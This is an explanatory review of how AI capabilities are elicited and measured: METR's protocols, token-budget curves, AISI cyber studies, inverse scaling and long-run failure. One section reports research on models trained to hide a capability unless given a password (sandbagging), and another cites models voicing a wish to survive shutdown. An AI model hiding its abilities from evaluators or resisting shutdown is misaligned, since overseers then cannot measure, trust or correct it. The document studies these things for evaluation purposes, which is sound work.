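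One of METR's checks deliberately favours higher scores. Evaluators may exclude or rerun runs that failed for spurious reasons, but if the total score falls as a result, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. This makes sense for an upper estimate of capability, because a bug in the tester's scaffold wouldn't stop a determined attacker with their own scaffold. Someone who wants to rank models would find the check odd, and would object even more to counting a failed run as a success.

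The guidance belonged to an example protocol for risks from autonomous agents. In that protocol, METR recommended a token budget worth at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. It sorted tasks into seven levels, where level $\ell$ holds tasks that take a human between $4^\ell$ and $4^{\ell+1}$ minutes, and turned the average success rates $\bar p_\ell$ into a single figure in hours:

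$$L = \sum_{\ell=0}^{6} \bar p_\ell, \qquad H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

An agent with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and 0 on the last two has $L = 3.34$, so $H$ is 1.7 hours. The evaluator then adjusts the score for what further elicitation or training might add, and compares the result with thresholds for actions such as releasing the model. METR would not defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very conservative rule. If $H$ was below one hour, the model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold increase in scale.

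To estimate roughly how large the adjustment should be, METR tested a series of agents built on GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each task. The raw model, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5%. OpenAI's June 2023 version, after *post-training* (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools), succeeded on 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then put considerable effort into improving the agent. It added tools for browsing and file editing, and it trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

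OpenAI's post-training thus improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's later work improved it much less. Two agents that METR took from open-source projects did noticeably worse than its own simple one, so evaluators can easily lower measured capability by accident. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, credits METR with showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version, but the GPT-4 experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The experiment had other weaknesses, some of which would make the gap look too large and others too small. METR chose tasks partly because its agents could do some of them, and it had to use OpenAI's restricted fine-tuning service because it had no access to the weights.

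These documents are now mostly out of date. METR called its protocol version 0.1, and it published the elicitation guidelines before carrying out a full evaluation with them. It has since replaced the sum over levels with the fitted time horizon. A leading model can no longer be cleared under the one-hour rule, since METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though on other tasks and with a different formula. Tuning on development tasks has lasted longer, and METR still fixes spurious failures there before its scored runs. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still refers people who test agents to the 2024 protocol.

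### Models trained to hide a capability

The GPT-4 experiment measured how much elicitation added, but not how much capability it missed. Measuring that requires a model whose true ability is known in advance. In *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, researchers created such models by training language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password, as an evaluator would have to.

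They tried prompting, *activation steering* (changing the model's internal activity directly while it runs) and fine-tuning against two kinds of lock. The first was the kind used in standard *password-locked* models, which already existed. The second relied on *circuit-breaking*, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity, and it resisted elicitation better.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual capability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Combinations of techniques seemed to do better than single ones. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

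The most worrying result for evaluators is that prompting worked on multiple-choice questions but missed the ability to write code. Someone who had validated prompting only on the multiple-choice test would have had no warning of this failure. Fine-tuning on enough worked solutions also teaches a model new things, so the evaluator may be measuring an ability that the model didn't have before. That matters less when the worry is theft, since a thief can train the model too. It is also unclear how closely a lock that researchers installed resembles the ways ordinary models fall short, most of which nobody designed.

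### Agents that stop before the budget does

A model can also underperform without any lock, by submitting too early. Experiments on "under-elicited" agents, published in June 2026, studied this with a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's preferences. The agent wrote a prompt, a smaller model wrote poems from it, and the judge scored as many of the poems as the agent requested. Each score used one *label* from a fixed budget, and the agent could revise its prompt any number of times before submitting.

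When the researchers raised the label budget, the agents used more labels in total but a smaller share of the budget. This weakens the easiest form of elicitation, raising the cap. A flat stretch in a capability curve may partly reflect agents stopping with plenty of budget left.

The researchers tried several ways to keep the agents going at a budget of 10,000 labels. In the "work harder" loop, the scaffold intercepted each submission, saved it, and prompted the agent to look for improvements. The agents kept replying, but in 13 of 15 runs they wrote that they had reached a plateau or exhausted their options, and then stopped spending labels. Those runs had more than half of the budget left on average. Another scaffold unlocked the final evaluation only after the agent had spent 95% of its labels. The agents spent them largely by having the judge score large batches from prompts they had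 already tried, and their scores improved little.

Two methods that shortened the agent's history worked much better. In a *handoff*, the scaffold stops the agent when it submits and starts a new one with the saved prompt, a summary from the previous agent and all the files. The other was compaction every 40,000 tokens. Both also helped at 1,000 labels, where agents already used nearly the whole budget, apparently because the agents did more analysis for each label. At 1,000 labels, compaction and a staged form of handoff used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the same prompt alone.

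Telling agents that the task was learnable and that a near-perfect score was possible also raised their scores, without increasing the number of labels they used. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the sentence about learnability raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. Handoff and prompting together roughly doubled Opus 4.6's score at every budget.

Some of that gain comes from information. The researchers knew that a near-perfect prompt existed and told the agent so, which in the terms of Yang and colleagues changes $I$, the information visible to the solver, as well as the scaffold $H$. Whether an evaluator should do the same depends on what the attacker would know, since an attacker who knows that a solution exists tries harder than one who doubts it. The handoff result doesn't have this problem, because the scaffold tells the new agent only what the old one had found. But all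 of these results come from one kind of task with five hidden judges, and some other attempts failed, including a long prompt that urged the agent to really try.

### The duty to elicit in frameworks and European law

Developers' own safety policies and European guidance now mention elicitation explicitly. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice to help companies comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but a company that signs takes on its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant one, in Appendix 3.2 of the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that

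- minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test;
- match the capabilities of potential misusers;
- match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model.

Test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts are among the things that a signatory might adapt.

"State of the art" means that a company must adopt better methods as they appear. But the summary contains no number, and nobody can directly check whether a company has minimised under-elicitation, because that would require knowing $g$. The commitment to match potential misusers is easier to test, because an auditor can ask which attackers the company had in mind and whether its budget and tools at least matched theirs.

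Company frameworks tend not to show convincingly that their elicitation matches what potential attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes this as a scoring criterion. One framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tool use as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave it 50% because it did not explain why those methods were enough or connect them to what an attacker might do.

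*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels, from black-box testing with minimal information to full access to the model's internals. The level matters because an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune. In the results on hidden capabilities, fine-tuning was the only method that recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code.

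### What a failed search proves

An evaluator who finds a prompt that makes a model write a working exploit knows the model can write one, but after fifty failed prompts, another might still work. *The Elicitation Game* begins from the fact that people have repeatedly drawn new capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. An upper estimate based on a failed search is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and some researchers argue that nobody can currently set a real upper bound.

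Defenders of elicitation can accept this and settle for a weaker claim. A company deciding on safeguards for the next six months doesn't need to know what a thousand researchers could achieve in ten years. METR's test was whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve on the result, and it suggested having another team try afterwards, which makes the claim falsifiable. Evaluators can also repeat the test as methods improve, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking such changes. Repetition helps while a model stays on a company's servers, because the company can still add safeguards. It helps much less once the weights are published, since nobody can recall them.

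A second objection is that the search can push the score too high. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and each solves any given task with probability $p = 0.4$, independently of the others. An evaluator runs all ten on the same $n = 100$ tasks and reports the best. The expected result is approximately

$$p + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.40 + 1.54 \times 0.049 \approx 0.475,$$

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Pure selection has added more than 7 points, and anyone who reruns the winner on fresh tasks should expect 40%. Real tuning can do worse, because engineers also write fixes that suit only the tasks they have read.

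The three-way split removes this bias but makes the final score less precise, which matters a good deal to safety evaluators. If a quarter of 100 tasks are held out, the final score rests on 25 tasks, and a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 59%. An evaluator who wants to be sure that a model is below a threshold then has to write more tasks or repeat runs. METR's rule in 2024 was to keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval lay below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or else to treat the model as above it. Repeating runs reduces the noise from random variation in the agent's performance, but not the noise from sampling only 25 tasks.

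Tuning also makes models harder to compare, as advocates of a standard protocol would point out. The International Network says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do. This keeps grading consistent but does not address the advocates' worry that an evaluator may try harder on one model than on another.

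### Whether the effort pays

Heavy elicitation also takes a lot of engineering time, and some researchers doubt that it is worth doing for each new model. Developers replace their flagship models every few months, so a team that spends half a year getting the most out of one will finish when a newer model already does the same work better and more cheaply. The tasks people care about also change, from chat in 2023 and 2024 to agentic coding since. These researchers think the field leaves most of a model's ability undiscovered because training the next model is a better use of the same engineers.

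That argument is strong for a company that wants useful products, but weaker when the concern is safety. A leaked or openly published model stays in circulation after its successor arrives, and people can keep improving it. However, most attackers would presumably also prefer the newer model if they could get it, so the old one matters mainly when its successors are better guarded.

Costs vary widely and sometimes have little to do with how hard the work is. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to development and the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. An evaluator who fixed this could afford many more attempts.

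*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers can use easy tests and weak elicitation early on, as long as they are running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. Most models would get only the easier tests, and those near the threshold would get the full evaluation. Developers would have to choose how far below the threshold to switch, and METR's GPT-4 figures suggest that one margin won't suit every model. A margin of 10 points would have covered the 8 points that METR added to a model with good post-training, but only 10 of the 25 points between the raw model and OpenAI's finished version. A developer who tests a raw model partway through training therefore needs a much wider margin, or has to do some of the post-training first.

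## The case for reporting capability as a curve over compute

An evaluator using a standard protocol has to pick one token budget for all models, and an evaluator trying to measure the most a system can do has to guess how large a budget is enough. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), favors publishing the success rate at every budget up to a very large one, because a benchmark score is one point on a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

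Suppose two models each solve 40% of tasks with 2 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, one still solves 40% and the other solves 65%. A table that reports scores only at 2 million tokens would miss this difference.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine learning conference ICML. He also proposes that developers update their safety frameworks to account for users who use a lot of compute. Current practice is far from what he proposes. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 benchmark papers, company announcements and leaderboards and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 56% no number of runs per task. When a source omits these details, readers can't tell where on a curve the published score lies.

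### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's evidence began with a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, published in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and reads the result. AISI used compaction in these runs, and Irregular used a similar method.

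Evaluators used to have a good reason to keep budgets small. Older models lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost. In the new runs, the extra budget helped the older models somewhat and the newer ones more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling added about the same number of points:

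$$s(b) \approx s(b_0) + k \log_{10}\frac{b}{b_0}.$$

Here $s(b)$ is the success rate at budget $b$, $b_0$ is a starting budget, and $k$ is the gain in points for each tenfold increase in budget. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. This 25-fold increase in budget gives $k = 25/\log_{10} 25 \approx 18$ points, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Doubling the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while doubling it from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million extra for the same gain.

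The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI says the sample was large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI also couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It cites METR's results as evidence that software tasks may behave differently. Consistent with this, METR's check with Claude Code found that raising the budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

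Irregular proposed using *cost per success* to decide how large a budget should be. This is the total cost of all attempts at a given cap, divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, an agent attempts a task ten times. Three attempts succeed, after 4, 6 and 12 million tokens, and the other seven would never succeed.

| Cap (millions of tokens) | Successes | Total tokens (millions) | Tokens per success (millions) |
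|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | 58 | 29 |
| 12 | 3 | 106 | 35 |
| 50 | 3 | 372 | 124 |

As the compute cap rises, the compute used per success first falls because more attempts finish, then rises because hopeless attempts keep running. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests that a sensible budget is the one where compute per success is lowest.

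METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, describes the same quantity for a single task as $C/R$, the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At the 6 million token cap, this is 5.8 million tokens divided by 0.2, or 29 million tokens. The measure is useful for deciding whether an attack would be worth paying for. Choosing a cap this way stops attempts too early for an upper estimate of capability, since an evaluator who caps this task at 6 million tokens records a 20% success rate for an agent that reaches 30% at 12 million.

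### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the cyber result holds elsewhere. Their main experiment covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks with the same ReAct scaffold, five times with oracle feedback and five times without. The team added AISI's existing runs on two cyber tests, all with oracle feedback. In one, ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string, with a cap of 50 million tokens. In the other, five models had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a cap of 100 million.

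To draw the curves, let $s_i$ be the credit that run $i$ finally earns. On most of the benchmarks this is 1 if any of its submissions is correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that credit. Then

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of runs. A run that solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at every larger one. The evaluator therefore needs only one set of runs, at the highest cap, and can read off every lower budget from the same records. The whole curve costs no more than its last point.

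This saving depends on the assumption that an agent would work the same way under a smaller token limit. The value of $S$ at 1 million tokens measures what an agent allowed 10 million had achieved after the first million. An agent that knew it had only 1 million might have worked differently, just as people plan a week's work differently from a day's. METR warns that the two kinds of curve match only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later, and says it doesn't know how large the difference is in practice.

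McFadyen and colleagues compared the score on each benchmark at its usual published budget with the score at their own cap. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
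| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the usual budget leaves an average of about 12 points unmeasured. The gap varies widely between models, with a reported spread of ±11.0 on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample has only twelve tasks, all from a public set that the newer models may have seen in training.

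The gain on Terminal-Bench is small because the budget rises only from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The curve is still rising at 9 points per tenfold increase, almost as fast as on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom beyond the usual budgets, but this fits only SWE-Bench Pro, whose curve is close to flat.

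This also explains why the paper and AISI's July briefing appear to contradict each other. The briefing reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It doesn't specify whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative, but either would be far larger than the gains in the paper.

Most of the difference comes from the starting budget. The leaderboards for these benchmarks don't set token limits. Terminal-Bench limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns to between 50 and 250. The team converted these limits into tokens by checking how many tokens its own agents had used when the limit would have stopped them. This gave about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measures gains from the top of each range,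 while the briefing starts near the bottom and so includes the steep part of the curve that the paper leaves out.

Both figures are correct, but they are useful to different readers. Someone whose own test already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would gain little from raising the limit to 30 million. The median time limit on Terminal-Bench is 15 minutes, far below the 3.3-hour maximum, so many published attempts on that benchmark are probably closer to the briefing's starting point than to the paper's.

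### Deciding whether a curve is flat

If a curve has levelled off, one score describes it well enough, given a reasonable budget. METR makes this point and adds that the common practice of reporting the score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning when the curve never levels off. An evaluator therefore needs a test for flatness. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

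$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percent and $g$ is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 64% at 5 million tokens and 66% at a cap of 10 million, then $g = 2/0.301 \approx 6.6$. The team calls growth weak when $g$ is below 1, so the curve in this example is still rising. To count as flat, a curve must gain less than 0.3 points in its last doubling.

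That threshold is strict for so little data. A FrontierMath curve for one model and one feedback rule rests on 60 runs, so a single success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points and gives $g = 5.5$. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 runs, two late successes are enough to push $g$ above 1. The measure can't distinguish a rising curve from one with a lucky late run. The team presents it as a description rather than a statistical test.

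By this measure, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

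A flat curve may also mean that the agents stopped working. The team's software ended a run when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. On HealthBench without feedback, every run ended this way, and none used up its 10 million tokens. So the flat curve there shows that this scaffold could not make use of more compute, though a better one might. The agents in the label-budget experiments stopped early in much the same way, and some of them improved a good deal once the scaffold handed their work to a fresh agent. McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their protocol.

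*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks over a longer range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent sampling provides a natural baseline. If one side submits the best of ten independent solutions and the other submits one solution from the same system, the odds are ten to one that the best of the eleven is among the ten. Using ten times the compute on independent samples therefore raises the rating by exactly 400 points.

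Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, which supports AISI's claim that larger budgets keep revealing more capability. But after an early peak, the gain from each further tenfold increase in tokens declined. Growth was therefore at best logarithmic, and each additional gain of the same size took more tokens than the last.

### What newer models do with a larger budget

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these possibilities. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

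For each benchmark, the team fitted a regression on the model's release date, the difficulty of the task and the interaction between the two. They scaled release dates so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The coefficient therefore estimates the difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty. Converted into everyday units, the estimates are:

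| Benchmark | Change in reach (points) | Tokens per solution, newest model relative to oldest | Change in reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | 25% | +22 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | 67% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | 51% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | 81% | +10 |

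Reach increased on all six benchmarks, and on three of them (FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks) the increase was clearly concentrated on the harder tasks. Efficiency is harder to compare because newer models solve harder tasks, which probably need more tokens. When the team compared only tasks that every model had solved, the token savings remained on the four benchmarks where they had appeared. On the capture-the-flag tasks, however, this restriction raised the newest model's token use from 25% to 40% of the oldest model's.

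METR points out that newer models are cheaper and also reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any price. If they were only cheaper, their curves would keep the same shape and shift to the left, and METR notes that the cost of reaching some fixed score would then be enough to track progress. A fixed small budget is likely to miss the improvement in the highest scores models can reach.

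AISI also claims that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. The evidence is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues ranked models by release date and by how steeply each model's curve rises once the model begins to solve tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

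The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached a similar result in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Over time the curves move up and the largest useful budget grows, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The claim that the gap between models widens with budget therefore seems sound for hacking, advanced mathematics and command-line work, but weak as a general rule. AISI itself reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

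### How the budget changes the cyber time horizon

AISI also estimates 80% time horizons from its capture-the-flag tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this low cap so that results from different years would be comparable.

In July it recalculated the horizons with larger budgets. As with the curve $S(t)$, a run that first succeeds between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens counts as a failure at the smaller budget and a success at the larger one. Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the long tasks first and lowers the horizon. At the current frontier, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose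 from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

For models released in the past year, the trend line through the best models was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper. This is only an illustration, because AISI estimated the 4.7 months over a longer period than the 60%.

This result is a problem for the standard-protocol view, because the small budget reduced the newest models' time horizons the most, which made progress look slower than it was. But AISI had a practical reason for the low cap. In May it wrote that success rates without the cap are so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate".

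That problem also affects the new estimate. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon lies beyond anything AISI measured. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. When nearly every run succeeds, the data give very little information about the task length at which the success rate would fall to 80%. AISI used a penalised logistic fit, which restrains extreme parameter estimates and so helps keep the horizon finite in such cases, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. There is good evidence that the horizon rises a lot with the budget, but much weaker evidence that it rises to 14 hours. Some of this uncertainty also applies to the 60% figure.

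### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra tokens sometimes lower a model's accuracy, so evaluators cannot simply use the largest budget available. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In one, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

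"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The "controlled" setup asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. The "natural" setup drew five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them by length, and compared the short ones with the long ones. On simple counting questions that included irrelevant probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups from nearly 100% to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probability statements, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. On prompts with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

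The controlled results are better evidence that the extra reasoning itself hurts performance. In the natural setup, the model determines how long it reasons, so it may reason longer on problems it was already likely to get wrong.

Another task asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, of which hours of study had the strongest correlation with the true grade (0.73). As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This decline largely disappeared when the prompt included example students with their grades, so the shape of the curve depended on the prompt, which is also part of the protocol. On logic puzzles in the controlled setup, Opus 4 first improved with more reasoning, then got worse, then recovered. An evaluator who looked only at the slope over the last doubling would have missed the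 dip.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They also tested models from 2025 that answered in one go without tools, so their results don't transfer directly to an agent that can run its code and see that it fails. Other work also supports the effect. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks, and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when models change their answers and linked extended reasoning with abandoning correct ones.

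The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't show performance getting worse. A run keeps its credit once it has earned it, so $S(t)$ can only rise or stay level. When the team rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly shows that models' ordinary accuracy is lower than it would have been if they had been stopped at their first correct answer.

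$S(t)$ measures whether the model had found a correct answer by the time it had used $t$ tokens. This is close to what matters for hacking, because an attacker can tell when an attack has worked. A patient who asks for medical advice can't tell whether the advice is correct, and gets whatever answer the model ends with. For such tasks, an evaluator should also plot the accuracy of the final answer, using separate runs at several token budgets. This accuracy may fall as the budget grows.

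Longer reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed no wish to survive in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%. Gema and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover the full range of reasoning lengths, a recommendation that applies whether accuracy rises or falls.

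### What a curve costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run in the March study cost about $10 and the most expensive cost under $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each costs about $3,550 per model, which a government institute or an AI company can easily afford. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

However, costs rise quickly for longer tasks. The research organisation Epoch runs MirrorCode, a test in which models recreate existing software from scratch. One recent model got further on it than its predecessors but used as many as 1 billion tokens. Time is also short, because developers release new models quickly and evaluators often have to finish before a release.

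One way to save money is to stop repeating a task once its outcome is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) introduces optstop, a free tool that tracks the uncertainty of each estimate during an evaluation and stops sampling a task or group of tasks when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what a safety evaluator is looking for. In AISI's tests, it saved 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates.

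Those tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of separate questions. Agent evaluations with five runs per task have far fewer repeats to cut, and AISI acknowledges that leaner designs may save less. The tool also doesn't shorten individual runs, so it doesn't reduce the tokens used in a run with a 50-million-token budget. Predicting the high end of a curve from runs with small token budgets would help much more, but AISI lists this as an open question.

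Someone who has paid for a curve still has to use it to make a decision, and curves can cross. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million, and two invented models score as follows:

| | 1 million tokens ($2) | 10 million tokens ($20) |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40% | 46% |
| Model Q | 30% | 55% |

Neither model is better at every budget. METR describes a way to turn such curves back into a single number by setting a dollar value for a success and letting each model work at its best budget. If a solved task is worth \$100, P is best at 1 million tokens, where its average value after costs is \$40 - \$2 = \$38, and Q is best at 10 million, where the average is \$55 - \$20 = \$35. If a solved task is worth \$1,000, both are best at 10 million tokens, where Q averages \$530 after costs and P averages \$440.

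A company that automates routine work may be in the first position, and a well-funded attacker seeking access to one valuable network may be in the second. McFadyen and colleagues write that, for misuse, the low end of a curve shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what well-resourced groups could do. Token prices are also falling, as AISI notes, so a criminal may be able to afford in a few years a token budget that only a government could afford this year. A published curve would still be useful then, because readers could look up the new budget without rerunning the model.

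## The case for testing under sustained load

A capability curve shows what an agent can achieve on one task as its budget grows, but not whether the agent could do fifty jobs in a row when each depends on the one before. An agent that keeps a company's accounts can also corrupt records in March that it got right in January, and the curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't show such a loss. Some researchers therefore argue that scores on short, separate tasks overstate what a system can sustain, and that evaluators should measure long runs directly.

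### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of a long run assumes that the agent must complete $n$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing the run, and the number of steps after which half of all runs have failed (the *half-life*), are then

$$P(n) = p^n, \qquad n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, an agent completes a 100-step run about 37% of the time, and its half-life is 69 steps. At $p = 0.999$, it completes the run about 90% of the time. A long run makes this difference obvious, but a test of 100 separate steps would barely distinguish the two agents, since on average one would get 99 right and the other 99.9.

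Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data, measuring length in human minutes instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, then its 50% time horizon $h$ is its half-life, and it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains how an agent can manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, even though the longer task may be just two days of similar work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

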